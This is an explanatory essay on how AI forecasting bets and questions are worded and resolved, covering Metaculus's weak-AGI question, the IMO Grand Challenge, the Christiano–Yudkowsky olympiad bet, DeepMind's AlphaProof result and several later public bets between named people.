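The weak question requires a single system to pass all four tests, so passes by different models can't be combined. Most people who comment on the question name the Atari game as the remaining obstacle. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that left only the game. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. Because these are three models, released over about five years, their results don't count as three passes out of four, even if a newer model could easily repeat the Winograd and SAT results.

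The same problem came up in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, but its only evidence on the Turing test came from earlier GPT models. It also did not credit Astra with a mathematical proof, because a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model had produced it.

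OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Under Metaculus's rules, a developer's statement can resolve the question only if it says that the system meets the four criteria, and Brockman named none.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is probably no longer beyond the best models. In 2023 the software researcher Andy Matuschak thought that a specially trained GPT-4 could pass the other three tests, and that its main trouble with the game would be speed, since it took too long to choose each move. That may not matter, because the clause limits the *equivalent* of real-time play, which seems to let the game pause while the model thinks. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* was less encouraging. It found that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, struggled with spatial relationships. By September 2026, according to AGI Society, Astra needed fewer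 actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Astra could pass the game test, because those games wait for the player to move and *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps.

The game clause, combined with the requirement that the same system pass everything else, is therefore the immediate reason the question is still open. Somebody could satisfy that clause with a few weeks' work and a recording. The SAT clause would then be harder to satisfy, because a developer would have to say how many old exams were in the training data, and the number would probably be more than nine. The panel could overlook that on the grounds that memorisation no longer explains such scores, but forecasters cannot know whether it would.

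The delay also affects Metaculus's forecast of the time between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, which had a median of 28.1 months in the second half of 2026. The count can't start until the question on weakly general AI resolves, so a long wait for someone to finish an Atari game would shorten the interval even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

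## The olympiad challenge of 2019 and the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI may stay open because nobody has much reason to run its tests. Bets on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad avoid that difficulty because the organisers set new problems every year and publish the scores and medal cutoffs. Bettors therefore know when the test will happen and roughly what score the AI needs. Most of their arguments have been about what the AI is allowed to use.

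### Six problems in nine hours

Each country sends up to six school students to the IMO, where they sit one paper on each of two consecutive days. According to the IMO's description, each paper lasts four and a half hours and has three problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. The 2024 contest drew 609 students from 108 countries (Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, 2025, *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad*).

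Students have to write proofs. The research group Epoch AI explains in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that a correct answer without a proof gets at most one point. Roughly the top 8% of students win gold. Four complete solutions (28 points) were enough for gold in three of the ten years that Epoch AI looked at, and students needed more in the other seven.

### The Grand Challenge and its rules

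In 2019 the computer scientist Daniel Selsam and several colleagues challenged researchers to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). De Moura (2019) announced the challenge that September in *IMO Grand Challenge*. There was no prize money, and when someone asked about a reward, de Moura offered glory and "AI legend status". The rules on the IMO Grand Challenge page were short, and the organisers called them a preliminary proposal.

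- The AI receives each problem in the formal language Lean and must return a formal proof.
- Lean must be able to check each proof within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge needs for a student's solution. There is no partial credit.
- The AI has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with no other limit on computing power.
- It may not use the internet.
- Its developers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest, and other people must be able to reproduce the result easily.

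Formal proofs remove most disputes about marking, but they are harder to use when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose a problem asks how many roots an equation has. If the person who translates it into Lean writes "prove that there are three roots", the AI no longer has to work out the number. If the translation asks only for some number *n* and a proof that *n* is the number of roots, the AI can define *n* as "the number of roots of this equation" and finish in one line. A human examiner would reject that answer, but Lean's logic allows it.

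Lean users argued about this for years in *Current status?*, a thread that Lacker (2020) opened, but the committee behind the challenge never chose a solution. Joseph Myers, a two-time IMO gold medallist who has helped select the contest's problems, suggested an "easy mode" in which the translation includes the answer. Anyone who used it would have to say so, and could not claim to have solved the original problem.

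In January 2023 Myers also argued for a freeze rule, under which entrants would finish their coding and training before the contest so that the AI could not have learned from someone's solution to the same problem. He wanted entrants to declare in advance that they were taking part, because otherwise the public would hear only about successful attempts. He also wanted independent agreement on the formal statements.

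The open-source rule is also a freeze rule, since developers can't quietly change a program they have published. But it was the rule that companies were least likely to accept. Selsam conceded this in May 2021 in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, a discussion that Rute (2021) began. He wrote that the rules would have to change if the winning network were an organisation's only billion-dollar model. He also expected the committee to accept an AI that read and wrote ordinary prose, which he thought would be "absolutely amazing".

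The committee never had to make that decision because it was no longer active. In November 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the committee, called the challenge "basically an inactive idea" in the thread *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, started by Rute (2024). Buzzard added that Selsam had lost interest after concluding that informal proofs were the way forward.

In July 2025, AI companies reported gold-level scores using private models and informal proofs. One participant in Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025) suggested relaxing the old rules, but Buzzard replied that they were meant to require proof software and open-source methods. Nobody in the discussion argued that the companies had met the original challenge.

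### Eight per cent against sixteen

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both well-known researchers on the risks of advanced AI, were debating how suddenly AI would become powerful, and they looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed. Christiano published the resulting bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025, under the "time controls etc." of the Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16%.

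They staked no money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit for a win. One bit is a factor of two, and a gold medal is twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, if taken as exactly 16%, as on Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain a factor of only 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.10, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first wrote that readers should adjust how much they trusted each man by these factors, but he withdrew that advice after a commenter objected that neither of them had spent much time on the question.

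Christiano expected to change his mind if he lost. He thought he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. A silver medal would change neither estimate. He gave perhaps a 20% chance to a bronze or silver and said it would earn Yudkowsky nothing.

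Yudkowsky objected to the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement almost as soon as he read it. He called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast resolve false even if the capability existed. He therefore applied his 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025" instead.

This was a fair complaint, and Selsam had already partly agreed with it. A company with the best mathematical AI would have little reason to give it away before a school contest, so the open-source rule would have made the bet about business strategy rather than mathematics. But Yudkowsky's new wording also dropped the condition that somebody build the AI before the contest. Christiano's summary kept that condition, and Yudkowsky never said which version he preferred. The "etc." plainly no longer covered the open-source rule, but readers couldn't tell whether it still covered formal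 proofs.

### A formula for the hardest problem

Christiano made a second forecast, of 4%, that an AI would solve the "single hardest problem" at one of the same contests. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure:

- normally, take problem 6;
- take problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry;
- also take problem 3 if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra.

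Problems 3 and 6 come last on their days and are usually the hardest. The exceptions exist because a problem that is hard for students can be easy for machines. A program can turn most geometry problems into equations and solve them by calculation. Combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging things, more often requires an idea invented for that one problem.

Commenters quickly found flaws in the formula. One pointed to problem 3 of the 2005 contest, an inequality that a program could prove in one line by rewriting an expression as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. If problem 6 had been geometry that year, the formula would have selected problem 3 as the hardest. Christiano accepted the point. He guessed that over four contests there might be a 10% chance of the formula selecting an inequality like that, and a 50% chance that a serious attempt would then solve it. The resulting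 5% was more than the 4% he had given for all routes together. He kept his forecast unchanged and said readers could mark him down if it failed that way.

Another commenter, who had won an IMO silver medal and served on the jury of a harder contest, thought the gap between the two forecasts was far too small. In 2015, for instance, the five easiest problems included two geometry problems and two algebra or number theory problems of kinds that suit machines. A specialised program might have scored 35 points that year and still been far from able to solve problem 6.

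Christiano considered asking an expert who didn't know the AI's results to name the problem that looked hardest for a machine. That would probably have been more accurate than the formula, but it would have required a suitable expert every July, while the formula requires only the subjects of two problems.

### What Christiano would accept in 2025

Shortly after the bet appeared, a reader opened a Manifold market on it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano clarified there that he would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough of the new problems to earn gold.

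The AI could submit formal proofs in any proof system, or informal proofs of the standard expected from students. It could draft any number of informal proofs but could submit only one for marking. Myers (2025) argued for the same restriction that June, because the AI should decide which of its attempts deserve attention, rather than leaving people to pick the best of a hundred. Both sets of rules therefore allow best-of-*n* selection, as long as the checker is part of the AI system.

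Christiano kept the Grand Challenge's ban on partial credit but would let a company grade its own work if the result looked defensible. He didn't want to argue over whether a solution deserved six points or seven. If the grade was very uncertain, he would settle the bet using his own probability that the solutions deserved full marks. He would imagine an able team leader arguing the AI's case to the jury, and would lean towards "no" if a proof was so long that no student could have written it. Myers was stricter and wanted the markers who had graded the students' work on the same problems to grade the AI's.

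People could translate the problems into a formal language in any reasonable way. Christiano's test was whether seeing the translation would meaningfully help a human competitor, and the AI still had to find any answer the problem asked for. One weakness of this test is that a wording that doesn't help a person may be very useful to a program. Yutaka Nagashima, who was developing a theorem prover, told the Lean forum in 2023 that the way a problem was framed could dramatically change the difficulty of the search, so he wanted to do the translating himself. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* warns that separate translations by each entrant could introduce bias. Myers published a common Lean version of the 2025 problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025) and thought that entrants who used formal statements without agreeing on a shared version would deserve criticism.

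The time limit was 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. Christiano expected that a company might report times only for the problems its system had solved, so by default he would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems it hadn't yet solved. For example, if it solved problem 4 almost instantly and then solved problem 5, the second solution would count only if it took no more than two and a quarter hours, because he would assume that the system had spent the same amount of time on problem 6. The default would not apply to a system with its own explicit rule for allocating time.

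If a company didn't give a running time, Christiano would ask for it. If he got no answer and the design seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computation, he would assume that the system had run for too long.

"Built before the IMO" meant that people had written the software, the cluster of computers physically existed, and someone had chosen the software and parameters for the attempt. The cluster condition matters because there was no compute limit. Without it, the developer of a program that needed three days could claim that it would have finished within 4.5 hours on sixteen times as many computers.

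Christiano also ruled out two ways of winning by luck. A company could not define a hundred systems and report whichever won gold, or make a hundred attempts of 4.5 hours each and report the best. It could try a hundred approaches at once if each used no more than 1% of its computing power, and use any automatic rule to choose among them.

A hundred separate companies could each make a full attempt, however, and one success would settle the bet. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

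1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%,

which is the same as for one company making a hundred full attempts. This looks inconsistent at first, but it follows from the time limit. A hundred companies with their own computers can all finish a paper in 4.5 hours, while one company running its whole cluster a hundred times needs 450.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company adjusted its system after reading the problems. Christiano decided to give companies the benefit of the doubt for a week after the contest if there was no clear sign of tampering. After that he would be more suspicious, because a company that had everything ready beforehand would have little reason to wait.

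### The 28 points of 2024

A result from the previous year's contest would have tested several of these clauses. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two of the company's systems had together solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2, which is built for geometry, solved one. Myers and the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points, one below the gold threshold of 29.

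Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof tackled the problems.

1. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean as soon as the IMO released them, leaving a placeholder wherever the AI had to find an answer. Problem 5 defeated them for the whole first day.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general language model, proposed 500 possible answers to each problem that needed one. AlphaProof then tried to disprove them. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.
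3. For each problem, another program generated a very large number of variants, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof practised on these, learning from every proof that Lean accepted, until it could prove the original.

| Problem | Subject | Students with full marks, of 609 | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 413 | solved in 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | 156 | solved in 2–3 days |
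| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | 393 | solved in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 154 | unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | 5 | solved in 2–3 days |

Human translation wouldn't have disqualified the result, since Christiano's terms allow it. It probably didn't affect the score either, because in a side experiment DeepMind's own translation software handled problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

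The running time was a much bigger obstacle. Only problem 4 took less than 4.5 hours, so under the bet's terms the system scored 7 points.

Under the bet's rules, DeepMind's system was also a whole problem short of gold, even ignoring the time limit. Without partial credit, every score is a multiple of seven, so a cutoff of 29 is in practice a cutoff of 35. Under the students' rules, the system was one point short. A student in the same position might have picked up that point on problem 5, where 97 contestants scored exactly one. Gemini's guesses included the right answer to that problem, 3, but without a proof the system had no reliable way to pick it out. If the cutoff had been 28, the time limit alone would have decided whether the AI had won gold.

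A time limit with no compute limit partly tests how well developers can spread work across machines. Some people would call this one a technicality, because more chips can do the same work in less time. On a set of 258 past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips per problem, and 53.9% with an average of 50 chip-days. Fitting 50 chip-days into 4.5 hours would take about 270 chips per problem. DeepMind's main training run had used the equivalent of 4,000 chips for 20 days, so it probably had enough chips. But AlphaProof learns from its successes as it goes, and its later practice depends on its earlier practice, so 16 times as many chips would not necessarily make it 16 times as fast. In 2024, DeepMind hadn't shown that it could spread the work that far.

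The freeze rule is harder to apply. DeepMind halted AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the IMO released the problems, but then let the network keep learning from variants of those problems. Myers's wording would exclude this because it requires training to end before the contest. However, he wanted the rule to keep the AI from reading solutions, and AlphaProof had to find its own. Christiano's clause requires that the "parameters" be selected beforehand. In machine learning that word often means the numbers inside a network, which changed during the contest, but he was more likely worried about people changing the system. Learning by a procedure that the developers had fixed in advance seems closer to a student working through easier examples in the exam room than to an engineer making repairs afterwards.

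The bet did not require a single system. If it had shared Metaculus's ban on systems "cobbled together" from specialists, the combined system might not have qualified, because AlphaGeometry 2 does only geometry and Gemini supplied the guesses.

Christiano's formula for choosing the hardest problem also got its first real test. Hubert and colleagues class problem 6 as algebra and problem 3 as combinatorics, so the second exception applied and the formula selected problem 3, which the AI had not solved. Most people would have picked problem 6, which DeepMind called the hardest in the competition. Five students solved problem 6 completely, compared with eight for problem 3, and its average score was slightly lower, at 0.396 points against 0.437.

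Christiano's 4% forecast relied on a formula for choosing the "hardest problem", and the formula worked as he had designed it. It excluded problem 6, which asks about functions that satisfy a certain equation, a type he had considered relatively easy for machines in 2022. The three-day running time would have ruled out the solution to problem 6 anyway. Across the 258 past problems, AlphaProof with its longest training solved 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The forecast was about difficult combinatorics, so the name "hardest problem" was misleading.

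Christiano thought the 2024 result matched his expectations fairly well. He had believed an AI might solve the easy problems, as well as geometry and some mechanical algebra and number theory, and he estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

### Whether a later model could take the 2024 paper

By early 2025 OpenAI had newer models, o3 and o3-mini, that reasoned at length before answering. On Manifold, the trader AdamK asked who was testing o3-mini on the 2024 problems, since a gold-level score might settle the market within a week. Another trader, Eric Neyman, thought only the 2025 contest could still count.

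AdamK pointed out that the bet covered several years of contests and that Yudkowsky had written about a capability existing by the end of 2025. AdamK saw no point in waiting five more months if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the 2024 problems. Neyman replied by quoting the words "built before the IMO" and describing a case in which o3 scored gold on the 2024 paper, but no AI built before the 2025 contest could do the same on the 2025 paper. Neyman thought the market would then clearly have to resolve "no", because o3 was not built before the 2024 contest.

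A third trader made the same point as Myers, that a model trained after a contest may have had the solutions in its training data. A company might honestly but mistakenly say it had excluded them. If the AI existed before the problems became public, nobody has to rely on the company's word.

Allowing old papers also gives an AI more chances to find one that suits it. Christiano noted in 2022 that a limited system's success depended on getting an unusually favourable paper. If 10–20% of papers suit such a system, and the years are independent, it has a 34–59% chance of getting at least one suitable paper in four contests. With all 65 papers from 1959 to 2024 to choose from, it would almost certainly find one. This may be why Christiano said that a bet on any past IMO, attempted at any time, would have deserved a "much much higher" probability.

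Other question writers had already closed this gap. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* explicitly excluded scores on problems from 2024 or earlier. A Metaculus question, whose criteria appear in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, accepted only the most recent contest at the time of the attempt. That wording is looser than Christiano's, because a company could build a model in December and test it on the problems from July.

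Christiano told the traders that he would judge by the 2025 IMO only and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. He later clarified that if companies could attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year, he would have given a probability of 10% instead of 8%, and that it would be "not crazy" for Yudkowsky to claim victory on that basis. He invited Yudkowsky to say how he would judge such a case. Yudkowsky's answer could affect the traders, because the market would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

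## Bets between named people, 2022 to 2024

Christiano's olympiad rules soon became part of another bet. In the spring of 2022, a blog post put the chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote Metaculus's question on a long Turing test, and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu thought this was much too high. That April, they listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach at most one of them by a set date.

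### Seven milestones and two early concessions

Takers could choose between two deadlines. For January 1, 2026 the odds were even, and Tomás B. staked $500 against the pair's $500. For January 1, 2030 the odds were 3:1 in the pair's favour, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against another $500. The milestones were:

- over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects;
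- over 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, without a calculator;
- over 80% on the competition-level programming problems in a set called APPS;
- gold at the IMO by Christiano's criteria, except that the AI need not be open-source;
- a single training run that used more than 10³⁰ calculations, or that would have cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices;
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, in less than 120% of the time a person takes;
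- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Either one model or an "ensemble" of several models working together could reach the first three. A developer could answer the law questions with one model and the chemistry questions with another. Such a system would not count under Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, because it is a set of specialised parts. Barnett and Besiroglu had no reason to exclude it, since they were betting on how soon anyone would get such scores.

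The ensemble clause is harder to reconcile with the rule for the programming problems. They are scored "top-1", which means a system submits one program per problem, and nobody may generate several and count the best. But an ensemble of twenty models could write twenty programs, try them on examples of its own and submit only the most promising. That would meet the one-program limit but still involve choosing among several. The terms don't address this case, but it would probably have been acceptable, since the ensemble would choose without seeing the hidden tests that decide the score.

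Dan Hendrycks, the benchmark's creator, banned calculators because he thought a program that can run code rarely needs to find a clever short argument. One reader objected that any sensible general AI would use a calculator. Another thought the ban was clear for a single large neural network but hard to apply to any other design.

Of the last two milestones, one was too narrow and the other too broad. The Tesla condition depended on one company, so a perfect record at Waymo would not have counted. The dishwashing condition was so broad that a reader imagined meeting it with an "almost entirely dumb" machine, too big for a kitchen, that used vibrating trays, an electromagnet for the cutlery and a vertical wind tunnel to separate the plates. The terms excluded robots that follow precise pre-programmed plans, but this would hardly apply to a machine with almost no plan to follow.

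Barnett's confidence fell within months. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. He also found that a version of GPT-2, a small and already dated model, had set the old record. He later concluded that he had misjudged nearly every milestone, though he still thought he was right about the one involving dishes. He noted that guessing scores 25% on MMLU, that a program could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and that most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime.

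Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, although he had a decent defence based on the bet's wording. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each subject. A reader argued that Britain's planned £900 million supercomputer met the billion-dollar condition, and Barnett replied that the condition referred to the cost of one training run, not of the machine. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he thought any win would rest on a technicality. He also didn't want to face years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023. One taker accepted the early payment but reserved the option to return it if things turned out unexpectedly well.

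The concessions ended both bets before anyone needed the clause on cheating, which might have been the hardest to apply. It excluded any result from a model whose training data included test problems. As with the SAT papers in Metaculus's question, few developers could have shown that their training data contained no MATH problems, so under a strict reading Barnett and Besiroglu could have challenged almost any score. In 2024 a reader pointed to a study that found lower scores when researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Another replied that such changes often make problems harder for people too, because the original numbers were chosen to be convenient.

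Another person interested in taking the bet for 2030 had wanted it to be void if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Someone then asked whether OpenAI had done that by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and the person who proposed the clause wasn't sure.

### Ten images for each prompt

The blogger Scott Alexander made a much smaller bet in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander staked $100 that an image generator would be able to combine objects as instructed by June 1, 2025. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new generator at the time, usually drew the right objects but combined them in whatever way seemed most ordinary. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought a real solution would require something close to full human-level AI.

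The astronaut was one of five test scenes. The others were a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Each prompt also specified a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. Alexander would choose the generator and make ten images for each prompt. He would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right "in every particular." The writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

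Nothing in the terms restricted the generator's design, its cost or whether a second program could rewrite the prompt first. The allowance of ten images was generous, too. Suppose a generator gets each image right one time in ten, independently. It will produce at least one correct image for a given prompt with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and it will manage three or more of the five prompts about 77% of the time. With one image per prompt, its chance would be under 1%. People pick out the correct image here, which Christiano would not have allowed at the olympiad. The bet therefore tested whether a generator could ever get a scene right, and a fairly unreliable one could win it.

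Some image generators at the time blocked requests to draw people, so the bettors agreed that robots could stand in for them. In September 2022 Alexander tried the prompts on Google's Imagen, using robots in place of people, and announced that he had won the three-year bet after three months. He counted the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. Commenters objected strongly, so Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked its labellers to judge. They accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the basketball was more orange than red, and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

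The bettors were partly responsible for the complaint about the farmer. They had agreed that a robot could replace a farmer, but hadn't considered how anyone would recognise a robot as a farmer.

| Date of images | Generator | Prompts passed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge |
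| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander |

The January 2024 count settled a forecasting contest on whether any AI would win the bet by the end of 2023. Traders had put the chance at 62%, and some were furious with Chen. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* describes the generator's pictures as fairly convincing, but raises the concern that a grader as strict as Chen might reject the basketball as not red enough. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

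On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The basketball's color was a judgment call, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

For three years, the disputes were about what the pictures showed, such as bells and basketballs, and never about how the generator had made them. That was a strength of the terms, but it also limited what the result could prove. Vitor's original objection was that these systems lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander took the result as evidence that understanding is only the matching of deeper patterns. He also reported that the winning generator failed on a longer prompt, with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key. Someone who shares Vitor's view can pay the $100 and still believe that these systems lack an internal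 model of the world.

### Ten tasks, and how separate the systems may be

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed on a broader test on December 30, 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the test's ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both have also promised to donate their own amount whoever wins.

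The tasks are to:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
2. do the same for new novels;
3. write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert;
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction;
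8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
10. convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

One system doesn't have to do all the tasks. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, but the tasks should not be done by "10 completely separate systems". The bettors clearly meant something stricter than that wording, because they also ruled out a "completely bespoke system designed for a single task" and agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Read literally, the limit on separate systems would permit nine of them, or eight, enough for the eight successes Brundage needs. Several versions of one model, each adapted to a task, would probably be acceptable.

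To help decide which systems count, the bettors suggest a budget of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. For eight tasks, that totals $8 million and about a year and a half of one person's work, which is enough to adapt a general system to each task but not to build eight new ones from scratch.

Only some of the tasks have rules about human help. The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve "little or no" human participation, while the programming task lets the AI ask its user questions. The ten person-weeks must therefore be for preparing the system, because ten weeks of editing a novel would be more than "little" participation. There is no limit on attempts. At $1,000 a draft, $1 million would pay for a thousand novels. If a person read them all and found the one that deserved a Pulitzer, the judges would have to decide whether finding it counted as human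 help.

Both men must agree on the panel of judges, which has broad discretion. It may consult anyone, take months to decide and assess how general the successful systems are. It may also credit a task that nobody has attempted, if the task was technically feasible within the budget by the deadline. This rule avoids the kind of delay that *Montezuma's Revenge* has caused on Metaculus, but the panel may have to judge an AI that doesn't exist, which is harder than checking a score.

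The mathematics task shows why some details can't be left to a panel. The original wording covered arbitrary proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. Proofs often depend on other results that aren't yet in a computer-checkable form, so converting one paper could require converting a large body of earlier work. Marcus and Brundage made the task easier by limiting it to 20 papers from different fields, all of which the AI must convert. The papers may rely only on results already in formal libraries, or on results that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading no more than *N* extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left *N* to be announced.

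The panel will judge the tasks as of the end of 2027, so none officially counts as done in December 2026, though some probably are in practice. In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than most people on unfamiliar games, which covers much of the video-game task. Existing systems could probably do the softened mathematics task. People already use models to discuss novels and draft legal briefs, but the panel must decide how often a model may make mistakes and still pass.

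To win, Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks. Three require prize-winning quality, so he needs at least one of those even if AI completes the other seven. A great mathematical proof, perhaps the easiest route, may not satisfy the Nobel task, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and the terms don't say whether a theorem is a scientific discovery. The Pulitzer task requires both fiction and non-fiction.

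Forecasters initially favoured Marcus, giving him an 83% chance in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. *2025 in AI predictions* records a related prediction Marcus made that year, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Even if that was right, it is limited evidence that Marcus will win the bet, because Brundage can combine the successes of different systems.

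### What counts as "Transformer-like"

The fourth bet is about how AI systems are designed, so its terms must be stricter about design than those of the other three. In 2022, Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that the Transformer would still dominate language processing on January 1, 2027. Neither man mentioned the stakes when he described the bet to interviewers.

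The Transformer is a type of neural network that Uszkoreit (2017) introduced in *Transformer* as an alternative to networks that read text one word at a time. Its attention layers compare each word with the words before it and weight each earlier word by how relevant it seems. They then combine information from the earlier words in proportion to those weights, so a word from many pages back can matter as much as the previous one.

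Rush was interested in a rival design called S4, a state-space model. A state-space layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it after each word. A text 100 times longer therefore requires about 100 times as much computation, while an attention layer makes about 10,000 times as many comparisons. Rush hoped that a small laboratory could find something radically better than the Transformer, but by October 2022 he expected to lose the bet (CS224U podcast, *Podcast episode*, 2022). He argued that companies plan their largest training runs years ahead and won't risk them on an untried design. Frankle expected Transformers to last because good basic designs are rare. In Gradient Dissent's *Jonathan Frankle*, he pointed out that convolutional networks, an older design for images, had survived for a very long time.

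The wording appears in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold market on the bet. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" holds the best results in "most benchmarked tasks" in language processing. The wording doesn't list the tasks or define "Transformer-like". One trader complained that the bet's web page contained no details.

In 2022 this probably seemed good enough, because Transformers and their rivals were easy to tell apart, but that is no longer true. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, written in 2026 by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, lists several recent models that mix attention with layers that keep a running summary. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 use Mamba, a later kind of state-space layer. The Chinese models Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use a related design called Gated DeltaNet.

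Lambert's colleagues tested the mixtures by building Olmo Hybrid, which is almost identical to an earlier Transformer except for its layers. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and it learned about twice as efficiently as the Transformer in its initial training. After further training, the hybrid was better on knowledge but worse on long reasoning.

Suppose a model like this leads most language benchmarks on January 1. Frankle wins if "Transformer-like" means that the model uses attention at all, but Rush wins if it means that most layers are attention layers, because three-quarters of this model's layers are something else. The bettors could also ask which ingredient matters more. In the Olmo experiments, a network made only of Gated DeltaNet layers beat one made only of attention layers, which favours Rush, but the mixture beat both, so attention still helped.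 With Mamba layers in place of Gated DeltaNet, both the mixture and the pure version did worse than the ordinary Transformer.

According to a trader who asked him, Rush said that a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each word, is a Transformer as long as its experts are. That doesn't settle whether a hybrid counts, since a hybrid mixes the two designs within the same network. On the podcast, Rush was unsure about diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise, when they consist mostly of Transformer blocks, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. Another trader asked on Manifold about Jamba, an early hybrid, but neither bettor gave a ruling.

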